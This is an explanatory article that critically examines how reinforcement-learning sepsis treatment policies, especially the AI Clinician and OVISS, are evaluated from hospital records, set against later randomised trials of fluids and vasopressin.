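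Newer evidence from real patients is less encouraging. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) built a policy in which a language model proposes doses of fluids and vasopressors and a separate value model picks among them. They evaluated it on 500 held-out patients, scoring survival as +1 and death as −1, slightly discounted. They also evaluated a policy of random doses and one from a conventional reinforcement learning method.

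| Policy | Doubly robust value (95% interval) | Fitted Q-evaluation | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 0.667 (0.644 to 0.691) | 0.567 | 500 |
| Random doses | −1.498 (−1.996 to 0.838) | 0.395 | 1.0 |
| Conventional method | −0.517 (−0.695 to 1.105) | 0.646 | 1.0 |
| New policy | 0.881 (0.762 to 0.968) | 0.685 | 1.9 |

For random doses and for the conventional method, the two estimators give results with opposite signs. The estimate of −1.498 is also impossible, since a policy's value cannot be lower than −1. Both estimators show the new policy improving on the doctors, and the interval looks reasonable, but one patient accounts for two-thirds of the total weight. Pei and colleagues limited the ratio at each step to between 1/20 and 20, and 47% of the new policy's ratios hit that limit.

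The test patients had about ten decisions each, so if lengths of stay did not change, a value of about 0.92 would mean that everyone survived. By this rough conversion, the estimate of 0.881 implies a death rate of around 2%, whereas 15.2% of these patients actually died. Pei and colleagues do not claim such a reduction, and they warn against reading their values as changes in mortality.

In the same study, even a simple network trained only to imitate the doctors had a low effective sample size, 2.46, because small departures from the estimated behaviour policy compound over a stay. The study also evaluated policies at a second hospital, with 571 patients, after blending each one with the doctors' own practice until the weights were reasonably even. The new policy's estimated gain there was 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172, so it was no longer distinguishable from zero. That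 analysis covered only vasopressors, so it isn't a direct replication.

Many researchers now report several estimators together. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026), for example, reports four because each trades bias against variance differently. This is sensible because disagreement between the estimates is a clear warning, but agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A doubly robust estimate usually contains the fitted Q-evaluation model, so the two are not independent, and every estimator will be wrong if the doctors acted on something missing from the records. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) treats agreement as a diagnostic that does not remove the need for the estimators' shared assumptions to hold.

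### A death rate of 11.87%, plus or minus 0.01

Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Imitator*, report one of the more striking results in this literature. Their method sorts doctors' past decisions into better and worse ones, infers a reward from that ranking, and learns a policy from the reward. They trained and tested it on 12,305 sepsis patients and compared it with five other methods, three of which appear here (ACIL, NFQ and D3QN):

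| Policy | Estimated mortality | Estimated value | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 21.36% | 9.40 | 37,915 |
| ACIL | 17.29% ± 0.22 | 0.83 | 545 |
| NFQ | 16.04% ± 0.56 | 12.80 | 80 |
| D3QN | 14.76% ± 0.53 | 3.47 | 1,266 |
| Smart Imitator | 11.87% ± 0.01 | 20.40 | 860 |

Taken literally, the last row means that the policy would prevent almost half of all deaths and that the estimate is accurate to a hundredth of a percentage point.

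The estimated death rate of 11.87% cannot be accurate to within ±0.01 percentage points. The test set was a quarter of the patients, or about 3,076 people. Even if a hospital had really treated all of them by this policy and 11.87% had died, the standard error from chance alone would be √(0.1187 × 0.8813 / 3,076), or 0.58 percentage points, nearly sixty times the printed figure. The ±0.01 may describe how much the result varies between runs on the same patients, but it does not describe how much it would vary with different patients.

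The effective sample size makes the estimate even less certain. The figure of 37,915 is for treatment steps, at roughly 12 per patient, so an effective sample of 860 steps amounts to about 70 complete stays. With 70 patients, the standard error would be 3.9 percentage points, even assuming the estimate has no bias.

There is good reason to suspect that the mortality figures are biased. Perera and colleagues obtained them by grouping patients by expected return and averaging the death rate in each group, but patients with a high expected return may have been less ill. The mortality figures are also hard to reconcile with the estimated values, because four of the five rival policies have a lower estimated value than the doctors, yet all five have a lower estimated mortality.

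Even intervals better than this one leave out much of the uncertainty. Pei and colleagues computed theirs by resampling patients while holding the fitted models fixed, so the intervals do not include the variation from refitting the models, which can be large. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups by their measurements, learned a policy from the groups, and then repeated the procedure from different random starting points. The resulting policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices.

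Grouping can also permanently destroy information. Lee, Zou and Kosorok prove in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) that records can determine a policy's value only if all the histories merged into one recorded state need the same weights. Without the severity column, the invented hospital's file fails this condition, because untreated severe patients need a weight of 5 and untreated mild patients need 1.25.

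Missing outcomes cause a similar problem when they are missing for reasons related to the outcome itself. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026) gives the example of patients who skip a health questionnaire because they are getting worse. Both importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation can then be biased, and a margin of error computed from the completed questionnaires will not reflect this bias.

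### Picking the best of many candidates

Researchers usually train dozens or hundreds of policies with different settings and keep the one with the highest estimated value. If they then report that same estimate, it will be too high, because the policy was chosen partly for its quality and partly because chance errors raised its estimate.

Suppose 100 policies all have the same mortality as current practice, and their mortality estimates are independent, each with a standard error of 2 percentage points. The lowest estimate will on average be about 2.5 standard errors below the true value, so the best-looking policy will appear to reduce mortality by about 5 percentage points when it has no effect. In practice, the bias is usually smaller because the policies are similar and are evaluated on overlapping sets of patients.

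Choosing the candidate policy with the highest lower confidence bound reduces the overestimate but does not remove it. The developers of the AI Clinician for sepsis chose this way among 500 candidates, according to Riachi and colleagues. If 500 candidates were independent and equally good, the highest estimate would be about 3 standard errors too high. A 95% bound subtracts at most about 2, so it would still be too high. Evaluating the chosen policy once, on patients whose records were not used to train or choose it, solves this problem.

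Choosing the policy with the highest estimated value also favours policies that hardly anyone followed. In Sun and Tang's data, about 94% of patients survived, and they scored survival as 100 and death as 0. Candidates with a small effective sample size had estimated values close to 100, and the estimates fell as that size rose. Chance would produce this pattern, because a group of ten such patients has a 54% chance of containing no deaths, and a policy whose estimate rests on that group will look perfect.

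Sun and Tang therefore required a minimum effective sample size, which they set by hand because no standard exists. Of the 16 policies they selected with one of their two training methods, nine fell below the minimum on the test set of new patients. One of these nine had an effective sample size of 2.19, yet its estimated value was 96.88, above the doctors' 94.09.

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) selected a policy more carefully in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*. They studied when to give loop diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid, to hospital patients who needed oxygen. They compared candidate policies over ten random splits of the 2015 to 2018 records and rejected any with an effective sample size below 10% of the validation data. They then tested the selected policy on 6,805 hospital stays from 2019. The policy left the decision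 to the doctors in 36 of its 60 patient states, and its effective sample size was 3,168, nearly half the test set.

The estimated benefit was correspondingly modest, with mortality falling from 6.2% to 5.7%, a difference of 0.52 percentage points (95% interval −0.03 to 1.05). Without the rule of deferring to doctors where treatment seemed to matter little, no candidate policy met the required effective sample size. With that rule but only one data split and one definition of the patient states, the procedure's worst policy had an estimated mortality of 7.5%, higher than the doctors'. These estimates can still be wrong if the doctors knew something the records omit. But I would trust a half-point gain based on this much data far more than a nine-point gain based on the equivalent of 70 stays.

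### Patients whose care happened to agree

Some studies skip these estimators and simply check whether patients did better when their doctors happened to follow the policy. They usually plot mortality against the difference between the dose given and the dose recommended. If the curve is U-shaped, with mortality lowest where the difference is zero, the recommended dose seems to be the right one.

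Comparing patients whose care agreed with a policy to the rest does not test the policy. In the invented hospital, patients who did not get the drug died half as often as those who did, because they were mostly mild cases, yet never giving the drug to anyone would cause more deaths. Importance sampling also relies on patients whose care agreed with the policy, but it gives the few severe cases among them enough weight to make up for the many severe cases who got the drug.

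Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the difference between the dose patients received and the dose their learned sepsis policy recommended, and got a U-shaped curve. They also got U-shaped curves for a policy of random doses and a policy of no treatment. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable. Sicker patients tend to get higher doses, so mortality rises with the dose whatever the policy recommends (confounding by indication). The learned policy chose among dose bands, and all but the highest band were close to zero on the graph's scale. For most patients, the difference from the recommended dose was therefore close to the dose itself.

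Gottesman and colleagues advised against such measures in 2018, but researchers still use them. For example, Perera and colleagues' results for Smart Imitator include an analysis of mortality against dose differences.

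## What became of the AI Clinician for sepsis?

The AI Clinician is probably the best-known treatment policy learned from hospital records. A team led from Imperial College London published it in 2018 and reported that its doses of fluids and vasopressors would have been better for sepsis patients than the doses their doctors chose. Eight years later, no published trial has tested its advice on patients.

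### Fluids and vasopressors

Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's own response to an infection. It affects about 250,000 people a year in the United Kingdom and kills about 48,000 of them, according to the registry entry for a later study by the team, Imperial College London's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*. Blood pressure falls, so the organs get too little blood, and doctors have two main ways to restore the flow.

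Intravenous fluid refills the circulation, but excess fluid collects in the lungs and other tissues and can cause organs to fail. Vasopressors narrow the blood vessels and make the heart contract more strongly. They work almost immediately, but too high a dose can raise blood pressure enough to cause bleeding or a stroke.

Guidelines leave many decisions about fluids and vasopressors to the doctor. The international Surviving Sepsis Campaign recommends at least 30 ml of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, or 2.4 litres for an 80 kg patient. Peake and colleagues point out that this recommendation is weak and that the guideline does not specify when to start vasopressors. A doctor choosing the next dose ten hours into a stay has even less guidance, which the team hoped to provide with a policy learned from records.

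### How the 2018 system worked

The developers built the system from 17,083 intensive care admissions to a Boston teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American units. The test data came from a database run by Philips, which employed one of the developers. For each patient, they used up to 72 hours of data from around the onset of sepsis, divided into four-hour steps. The data covered 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results and treatments.

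A clustering program then sorted every step into one of 750 patient states. The action at each step was a pair of doses, one for each drug. Each drug had five levels (none and four bands of increasing dose), which gives 25 possible actions.

The program counted how often giving each combination in each state led to every other state, and eventually to survival or death. It ignored transitions seen fewer than five times, so that the policy could not recommend something doctors almost never did. From these counts it calculated which action in each state would bring the highest long-run reward. Surviving 90 days counted as +100 and dying as −100, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step. In effect, the program worked out its policy in a simulator with 750 kinds of patient.

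The developers repeated this process 500 times, each time with a different random 80% of the Boston patients. They estimated the value of each policy on the remaining 20% by weighted importance sampling and kept the policy with the highest lower confidence bound. They then tested it on the Philips patients, whose records they had not used to choose it. The Philips database had no 90-day follow-up, so they used death in hospital as the outcome there.

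### An estimate near the ceiling

On a scale from −100 to +100, the AI policy had a median estimated value of 84.5 in the Philips data (interquartile range 84.3 to 87.7), compared with 56.9 (54.7 to 58.8) for the doctors. On average, the policy advised less fluid and more vasopressor than patients received. Patients were on vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have been on them 30% of the time under the policy.

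These values can be converted into death rates. Because of the discount, survival is worth 100 × 0.99¹⁷, or 84.3, after a stay of 18 steps and about 87.8 after 14. If stays lasted between 14 and 18 steps, the doctors' 56.9 corresponds to a death rate of 16% to 18%. The actual rate in hospital was 16.4%, so the conversion works well for the doctors. By the same conversion, the AI policy's 84.5 means that at most about 2% of patients would have died, a result that no treatment for sepsis has come near.

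The spread of the estimates is also suspicious. The lower quartile of 84.3 equals the value of a single survivor with an 18-step stay, and the upper quartile is within a tenth of a point of the value of a 14-step survivor. The developers also reran the test with laboratory results delayed by four hours, since doctors would not have had those results immediately. The quartiles were then 85.1 and 86.0, the values of survivors with 17 and 16 steps. We would expect this pattern if a few survivors carried nearly all the weight in most of the resampled datasets. The published article does not report the effective sample size, which would show whether they did.

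The developers also kept the AI policy fixed and estimated the doctors' behaviour policy 500 times, using a different clustering each time. The lower bound on the AI policy's estimated value exceeded the upper bound for the doctors in only 66.4% of these runs. The developers answered that their selection procedure discards models with low estimates, but this favours clusterings that make the AI policy look good.

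They also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give the recommended doses, and rose as the doses given differed more from those recommended. This is weak evidence that the recommended doses are better, because Gottesman and colleagues got similar curves when they replaced the recommendations with random doses.

The team later claimed a far smaller benefit than it had first estimated. Imperial College London's registry entry for the later study gives the potential gain as a 10% relative reduction in mortality. Among the test patients, that would lower the death rate from 16.4% to about 14.8%, which is at least a conceivable effect for a better dosing policy.

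### The 2019 dispute

The main critique, *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019), began with a result that the developers had published without much comment. For comparison, the developers had estimated the value of never giving any patient either drug, and in most of the 500 models this policy scored higher than the doctors' decisions. Jeter and colleagues asked how it could be better to leave septic patients untreated.

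The developers answered a month later in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They explain that when weighted importance sampling is used to evaluate a policy of giving no drugs, it discards patients who received any, so the estimate describes only the healthiest patients. They maintain that the AI policy does not have this problem. If it did, they argue, it would mostly recommend giving nothing, but it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave.

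The explanation of the no-drug result is correct, but it supports the objection. The weights are meant to correct for differences in severity, and they failed to do so in the same evaluation that favoured the AI policy. The argument about the AI policy's recommendations does not help, because the program learned its doses from the counted transitions. The developers used importance sampling only afterwards, to choose a model and estimate its value. A biased evaluation could therefore make a policy look better than it is even if it recommends plenty of drugs. Jeter and colleagues also mistake the role of importance sampling when they blame it for teaching the policy to avoid treating very sick patients.

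Their criticism of the evaluation is sounder. When a patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the doctors. If the AI policy recommends different doses, the same death barely affects its score, because that patient's weight is close to zero. Komorowski and colleagues reply, correctly, that the records cannot show which doses were right in such cases, but this means the policy's high estimate depends on the few patients whose doctors gave the doses it recommends. They accept that off-policy evaluation is "a very difficult problem" but defend their confidence intervals as safe enough for healthcare. The objection stands because weighted importance sampling is fragile over a dozen or more steps.

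#### A reproduction that was not one

Jeter and colleagues also tried to rebuild the system, using data from 5,366 Boston patients who had all received both drugs, and one-hour steps instead of four-hour ones. They plotted one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for much of a 15-hour period while their policy advised no treatment.

The developers have the stronger argument here. A model built with a different group of patients and a different step length is a different model, and one patient is little evidence about either. Komorowski and colleagues add that this patient's own doctors had tolerated a very low blood pressure for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressors, so there was probably some reason that the records do not show. In fairness to the critics, they had asked for the code in October 2018 but received a link to it only on 4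 February 2019, days before they posted their critique.

#### Four hours is a long time in shock

Vasopressors act within moments, but the system's data are summarized in four-hour steps. Suppose a patient's blood pressure collapses, the doctor starts a vasopressor, and the pressure recovers, all within one step. The summary may then show a normal pressure alongside a vasopressor dose, and the policy may learn that patients with normal pressure need vasopressors. The developers made this more likely by averaging repeated measurements but using the maximum vasopressor dose in each step.

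Komorowski and colleagues concede that four-hour time steps are "quite coarse" and call them a compromise with the available data. The objection to them is still valid, although shorter steps would have made the policy harder to evaluate.

Grouping patients into 750 states also discards trends, so an improving patient and a deteriorating one can be in the same state. The developers defend their model with a simulation of 2.5 million patient stays under the doctors' policy. Simulated mortality was 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data, and the average stay was 14.51 steps, against 14.42. This check is useful, but it shows only that the simulator reproduces average outcomes under the treatment it was built from. The AI policy depends on predictions about patients treated differently, which the simulation does not test.

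#### Which reward

The developers rewarded the policy only for patients' survival. Jeter and colleagues wanted it to earn some reward for keeping blood pressure in a healthy range too, so that it would learn the drugs' short-term effects. The developers reply that trials have found no difference in mortality between blood pressure targets, and that treatments which improve short-term measurements have sometimes worsened long-term survival. This is a good defence of survival as the goal, but it doesn't make it easier to tell which decisions earned the reward.

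The remaining points were narrower:

| Objection | Developers' reply | Which holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of the patients never received vasopressors, so they did not need the system | Deciding whether to start a drug is one of the hardest choices | The reply |
| The figures for the Philips data imply that 83.5% of patients had sepsis | Counting the patients without signs of infection, the rate is about 10.4% | The reply |
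| Six drug records a day, the minimum average for a hospital, could all fall within one four-hour step | They excluded every hospital with doubtful records | The objection, in part, since the reply does not address gaps within a day |
| Receiving much less fluid than advised went with far higher mortality in Boston but not in the Philips data | The Boston test group was small, and the graph lets an excess and a later shortfall cancel out | Neither, since the graph is weak evidence for both sides |
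| A ranking of influential variables does not explain any single dose | They agree, and meant it to describe the policy as a whole | The objection, for use at the bedside |
| The policy may give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure | It may have learned some wrong decisions and is not ready for clinical use | The objection |

Both sides agreed that nobody should use the system on patients yet. The original article called for prospective trials, and the reply described the system as "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly. Imperial College London's own announcement had a more hopeful headline, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*.

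### A search for dangerous advice

Some of the developers later worked with safety engineers at the University of York to check the policy for dangerous recommendations. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four hazards with clinicians' help and counted how often each occurred at 984,269 decision points in the Boston data.

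| Situation | Hazardous action | Times the situation arose | How often doctors took the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| Mean blood pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins, a rough sign of too little blood volume | No fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
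| Adequate blood pressure, high central venous pressure and more than 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 37.4% |

The doctors took one of these actions 21,489 times. The original AI policy would have done so 20,079 times, or 6% less often. Festor and colleagues then retrained the policy with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous action, and the number fell to 18,929, or 12% below the doctors' total. The penalty gave the policy the kind of short-term signal that Jeter and colleagues had asked for.

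The improvement is small. Oddly, a policy trained to avoid four specific actions still recommends them almost 19,000 times. A simple rule that blocks the hazardous dose in each of these situations would eliminate all of those recommendations.

It is also unclear how many of the doctors' choices were mistakes. The doctors tended to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise less ill, and may have judged that these patients could tolerate it. Some patients with bleeding around the brain need an unusually high pressure. Other patients may have been dying, although the team tried to exclude those whose treatment had been withdrawn. Festor and colleagues acknowledge these possibilities but did not measure whether patients fared worse after a hazardous action.

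The study's estimated values are a reason to doubt the 2018 ones. The original policy scored 99.5, the retrained one 90 and the doctors 0. With rewards of +100 for survival and −100 for death, a value of 99.5 means that almost nobody dies. A value of 0 means that about half the patients die, yet only 18.9% of the Boston patients in the 2018 study died within 90 days. Festor and colleagues rightly base their safety argument on counts of hazardous actions, which do not require estimating what would have happened to the patients.

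### Two hospital studies without published results

The next step was to connect the system to live hospital records. The first study, XP1, was to run in two National Health Service trusts in *shadow mode*, in which the doctors treating the patients would not see the advice. Its registry entry gives a target of 15 patients. According to the Health Research Authority's summary, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP1*, a research ethics committee gave a favourable opinion on 25 January 2022, and the team promised to publish in a peer-reviewed journal.

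In the second study, XP2, the system would run in real time on bedside computers in four intensive care units. The registry entry, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, lists a target of 64 participants, counting both patients and doctors. The aim was to find out whether the system could work in a busy unit, in preparation for a large randomised trial. The entry describes XP1 in the past tense, as a study in which off-duty doctors looked at batches of patient data, so at least some of that work probably took place.

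Searches of the web, PubMed and the main preprint server on 6 December 2026 found no published results from either study. The registry lists XP1 as still enrolling, in an Imperial College London entry dated 27 January 2024, and XP2 as not yet enrolling. A copy of XP2's record, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* (2023), lists its status as unknown, its last update as 28 February 2023 and its planned completion date as 30 June 2023. Registry entries are often out of date, so these don't show that the studies failed, but without published results neither study can count as evidence for the system.

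The team also had permission, dated 17 December 2021, to check the policy against past British records. Imperial College London's plan, *Retrospective Validation of the AI Clinician Algorithm for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, proposes testing whether patients who happened to receive the recommended doses did better, the same weak comparison as in 2018. The plan's page lists no output. Team members have since published work on how doctors respond to the system's advice, including *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management* (Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues, 2024), but that is a separate question from whether the advice helps patients.

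### Trials of less fluid and earlier vasopressors

Two large randomised trials have tested changing treatment in the same direction as the AI Clinician's average advice. CLOVERS, published in 2023, enrolled patients with sepsis and low blood pressure at 60 American centres. One group received vasopressors first, with extra fluid only as a rescue. According to *Molecular Phenotyping of Patients with Sepsis and Kidney Injury*, the protocol for the other group recommended two litres of fluid at the start and more as needed, with vasopressors as the rescue. Each strategy lasted 24 hours.

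ARISE FLUIDS, published in June 2026, made a similar comparison in emergency departments, mostly before patients had received the full amount of fluid that guidelines recommend. In the first 24 hours, 86.5% of the early-vasopressor group and 67.6% of the fluids-first group received a vasopressor. Among patients who received one, those in the early-vasopressor group started about an hour sooner.

| | CLOVERS | ARISE FLUIDS |
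|---|---|---|
| Patients enrolled | 1,563 | 1,000 |
| Median reduction in fluid | 2,134 ml | 1,108 ml |
| Deaths with less fluid and early vasopressors | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Deaths with more fluid first | 14.9% | 14.4% |

The CLOVERS figures, from *Fluids in sepsis*, are deaths before discharge home within 90 days, while the ARISE FLUIDS figures are all deaths within 90 days. Neither trial found a significant difference in mortality, and both groups in ARISE FLUIDS had a median of 76 days alive and out of hospital. Roughly pooling the two trials gives a difference in death rates of about 0.2 percentage points, plus or minus nearly 3 points.

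That margin is compatible with a modest benefit or a modest harm. The relative risk of death in ARISE FLUIDS was 1.14, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.54, so the trial does not rule out even the 10% reduction the team hoped for. One intensive care specialist commenting on the trial called it underpowered for mortality and thought the early-vasopressor strategy might be the more dangerous one.

These trials tested one strategy for everyone in the first day of care, whereas the AI Clinician sets doses for each patient every four hours for up to three days. It could advise more fluid for one patient and less for the next, though it tends to advise less on average, so the trials do not refute it. But if much of its claimed gain came simply from giving patients less fluid and more vasopressor, some of that benefit should have shown up in CLOVERS or ARISE FLUIDS. Any large gain would therefore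 have to come from matching doses to patients.

A little evidence suggests that such matching could matter. A later analysis of CLOVERS, *Fluid management for sepsis-induced hypotension in patients with advanced chronic kidney disease*, looked at 196 patients whose kidneys were already failing. Of those given less fluid, 21.7% died, compared with 39.4% of those given more. If the trial's two groups were about equal in size, the remaining patients must have done slightly worse with less fluid, with roughly 13% dying compared with 11% of those given more. Opposite effects in different groups of patients can average out to a difference near zero.

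However, researchers chose this subgroup after the trial, and it contained only 61 deaths. In ARISE FLUIDS, the effect on days alive and out of hospital did not differ meaningfully by age, sex, severity, lactate level, source of infection or earlier fluid. Even if some patients do need less fluid than others, no one has yet shown that the AI Clinician can identify them. That would take a trial that randomly assigned patients to treatment with or without its advice. In the XP2 entry, Imperial College London still describes such a trial as a future step.

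## Have later sepsis studies removed the known faults?

Later researchers have corrected some of the AI Clinician's faults, mainly by learning simpler policies and testing them on patients from more hospitals. But most still divide the records into fixed time steps, which can make an effect appear to come before its cause. OVISS, published in 2025, is one of the more careful studies, and a large randomised trial has since tested a similar change in treatment.

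### One drug, one decision

Norepinephrine is the usual first vasopressor for septic shock. If blood pressure stays too low, doctors can add vasopressin, a hormone that narrows the blood vessels through a different mechanism. According to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, guidelines suggest adding it once the norepinephrine dose reaches about 0.25 to 0.5 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute (µg/kg/min).

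Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, used reinforcement learning to find a better time to start vasopressin. They divided each stay into one-hour steps, for up to 120 hours after shock began. At each step the policy decides only whether to start vasopressin, whereas the AI Clinician chose among 25 combinations of doses. The reward combined survival in hospital with changes in blood pressure, lactate, norepinephrine dose and an organ failure score. These changes gave the program some feedback during the stay, as Jeter and colleagues had wanted for the AI Clinician.

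The team learned the policy from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals. They tested it on 628 other patients from the same hospitals and on 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. In that external group, the policy would have treated far more patients than the doctors did:

| | Doctors | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
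| Median time from onset of shock to start | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median lactate at start (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The policy differs from the doctors mostly in who gets vasopressin, and much less in how soon. It recommended the drug for 8,884 external patients, but doctors gave it to only 2,362 of them. Of those 2,362, only 338 (14%) started it in the hour the policy recommended. These are the only treated patients whose care matched the policy exactly, so the records contain little direct evidence about the policy as a whole.

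The policy's estimated reward, calculated by weighted importance sampling, was 31 points higher than the doctors' (95% interval 15 to 52). Among the 628 Californian patients, the difference was 15 points (−48 to 129). Kalimouttou and colleagues also found that the odds of death in hospital were lower for hours in which the doctor's decision matched the policy than for hours in which it did not (odds ratio 0.81, 0.73 to 0.91).

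Kalimouttou and colleagues weighted each patient based on how likely the treatment was, given their recorded condition, so recorded differences in severity should mostly cancel out. This is a better analysis than plotting mortality against the difference from a recommended dose, which can make even random doses look right.

That depends on the records meaning the same thing at every hospital, which is doubtful. At the onset of shock, 57% of the Pittsburgh patients were recorded as being on a ventilator, compared with only 1% of the Boston patients. A gap that large probably reflects differences in how the two databases record ventilation more than differences in treatment.

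The interval for one of the secondary results is also too narrow. The odds of needing dialysis were about half as high where care matched the policy (odds ratio 0.47, interval 0.46 to 0.49). Only about 1,470 external patients started dialysis after shock began. With that many events, even a simple comparison of two equal groups would have an interval of roughly 0.42 to 0.52.

### What the checks for confounding can detect

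Kalimouttou and colleagues did more than most to check whether unrecorded factors could explain their result. They report an E-value of 1.46, which means that an unrecorded factor could fully account for the lower mortality if it were associated with both agreement with the policy and death by risk ratios of 1.46 each. By the same method, risk ratios of about 1.27 would be enough to make the confidence interval include no effect. In patients this ill, an unrecorded factor could plausibly have associations that strong.

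The article describes the factor that would threaten its result as one that makes both agreement with the policy and death more likely, but such a factor would hide a benefit. To create a false benefit, a factor would have to make agreement less likely and death more likely. A family's decision to limit treatment could do this, because doctors would then be unlikely to add the second vasopressor that the policy usually advises, and the patient would probably die. The article lists no variable for such decisions, though it acknowledges that the data lacked the source of infection and how long doctors took to control that source.

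#### Negative controls

A *negative control* is a comparison in which the true effect should be zero, so any association points to a fault in the analysis. Suppose older people who get a flu vaccine are less likely to die in winter than those who don't. If they are also less likely to die in summer, when there is little flu, the vaccinated people were probably healthier to begin with. This example replaces the outcome with one the treatment cannot affect. Researchers can also keep the outcome and replace the treatment with something that cannot affect it.

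A negative control can reveal a hidden factor only if that factor also influences the control. Kalimouttou and colleagues used whether a death fell in an odd-numbered or an even-numbered hour as their control outcome, and found no clear association with agreement (odds ratio 1.17, interval 0.94 to 1.44). However, a factor that makes patients more likely to die should not affect whether they die in an odd-numbered hour, so this check would find no association even if confounding were severe. It might catch a programming error, but it provides almost no evidence about unrecorded severity. Deaths from advanced cancer would be a more demanding control, because frailty and limits on treatment affect those too.

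The control treatment was to start vasopressin in every patient two hours after shock began, which had an odds ratio of 1.10 (0.94 to 1.30). This strategy might help or harm patients, so its true effect is not known to be zero. The result still shows that the method does not make every policy of early vasopressin look good. It also counts against the simple claim that earlier is better. If the learned policy does save lives, the gain probably comes from choosing the right patients or the right moment.

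#### Smaller groups and different settings

The team then repeated the analysis in only those patients for whom the policy advised vasopressin and whose doctors eventually gave it, and the result was similar. This is evidence that treatment limits aren't the whole explanation, since these doctors had not ruled the drug out. However, the test is imperfect because it leaves out anyone who died before a doctor started the drug. The team found no clear association among patients whose doctors started vasopressin within 12 hours. Either the exact hour matters little once treatment is early, or the group was too small to show a difference.

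Changes to the technical settings did more damage:

| Analysis | Odds ratio for death (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91) |
| Hospital and unit characteristics added, Pittsburgh patients | 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01) |
| Discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99 | 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11) |
| Two-hour steps | Not significant |
| Equal weight for each part of the reward | Not significant |

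Some of these changes produce a different policy, which may actually be worse, and there may be a benefit even when the result is not significant. But there is no medical reason to prefer one-hour steps to two-hour steps for this decision, and a team that chose two-hour steps would have found no significant reduction in mortality.

The study's three simple rules are also a weak comparison. One is to start vasopressin when lactate is above 4, another when the norepinephrine dose is above 0.7, and the third when blood pressure is still low 12 hours after shock began. Under all three, only patients who are already very ill get the drug. A fairer comparison would have been a rule that a nurse could follow without a computer, such as starting vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.2, the median dose at which the policy would start it.

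### What the vasopressin trials found

Doctors had tested vasopressin in randomised trials long before OVISS. One of them, VASST, compared norepinephrine alone with norepinephrine plus vasopressin in a double-blind trial of 778 adults. According to NEJM Clinician, patients in the vasopressin group got the drug an average of 11.9 hours after qualifying for the trial, so VASST did not test early treatment.

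VASST found no overall survival benefit from vasopressin. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* reports that among patients with less severe shock, who needed under 15 micrograms of norepinephrine a minute, 26.5% of those given vasopressin died within 28 days, compared with 35.7% of the others. For an 80 kg patient, that limit is about 0.19 µg/kg/min, very close to the norepinephrine dose at which the OVISS policy typically starts vasopressin. The agreement is encouraging, but the difference in vasopressin's effect between less and more severe shock in VASST could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10).

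A later trial, VANISH, started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.16 µg/kg/min. Fewer patients needed dialysis, but mortality did not fall. *ABC’S of AI*, a guide for clinicians that uses OVISS as an example, gives a pooled relative risk of death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04) from trials of vasopressin and similar drugs. It advises caution because the benefit in OVISS is larger than in the trials. The OVISS odds ratio of 0.81 is closer to the trial result than it looks, though. About 41% of the external OVISS patients died, and when deaths are that common, this odds ratio corresponds to a relative risk of roughly 0.9, which is within the trials' pooled range.

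#### A trial that switches hospitals every month

The VASSPR trial directly tested when to add vasopressin. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, set in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Each hospital alternated monthly between two strategies, starting with one chosen at random. One strategy was to add vasopressin once other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine, and the other was to wait until they reached 0.4 µg/kg/min.

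The hospitals built the current threshold into the electronic order for vasopressors, and nurses started the drug when a patient reached it. Doctors could still depart from the strategy for any patient. Peltan and colleagues planned to compare deaths within 28 days according to the strategy in force when each patient entered the trial, regardless of the treatment the patient then received. This removes confounding from unrecorded facts, because the month determined the strategy regardless of the patient's condition.

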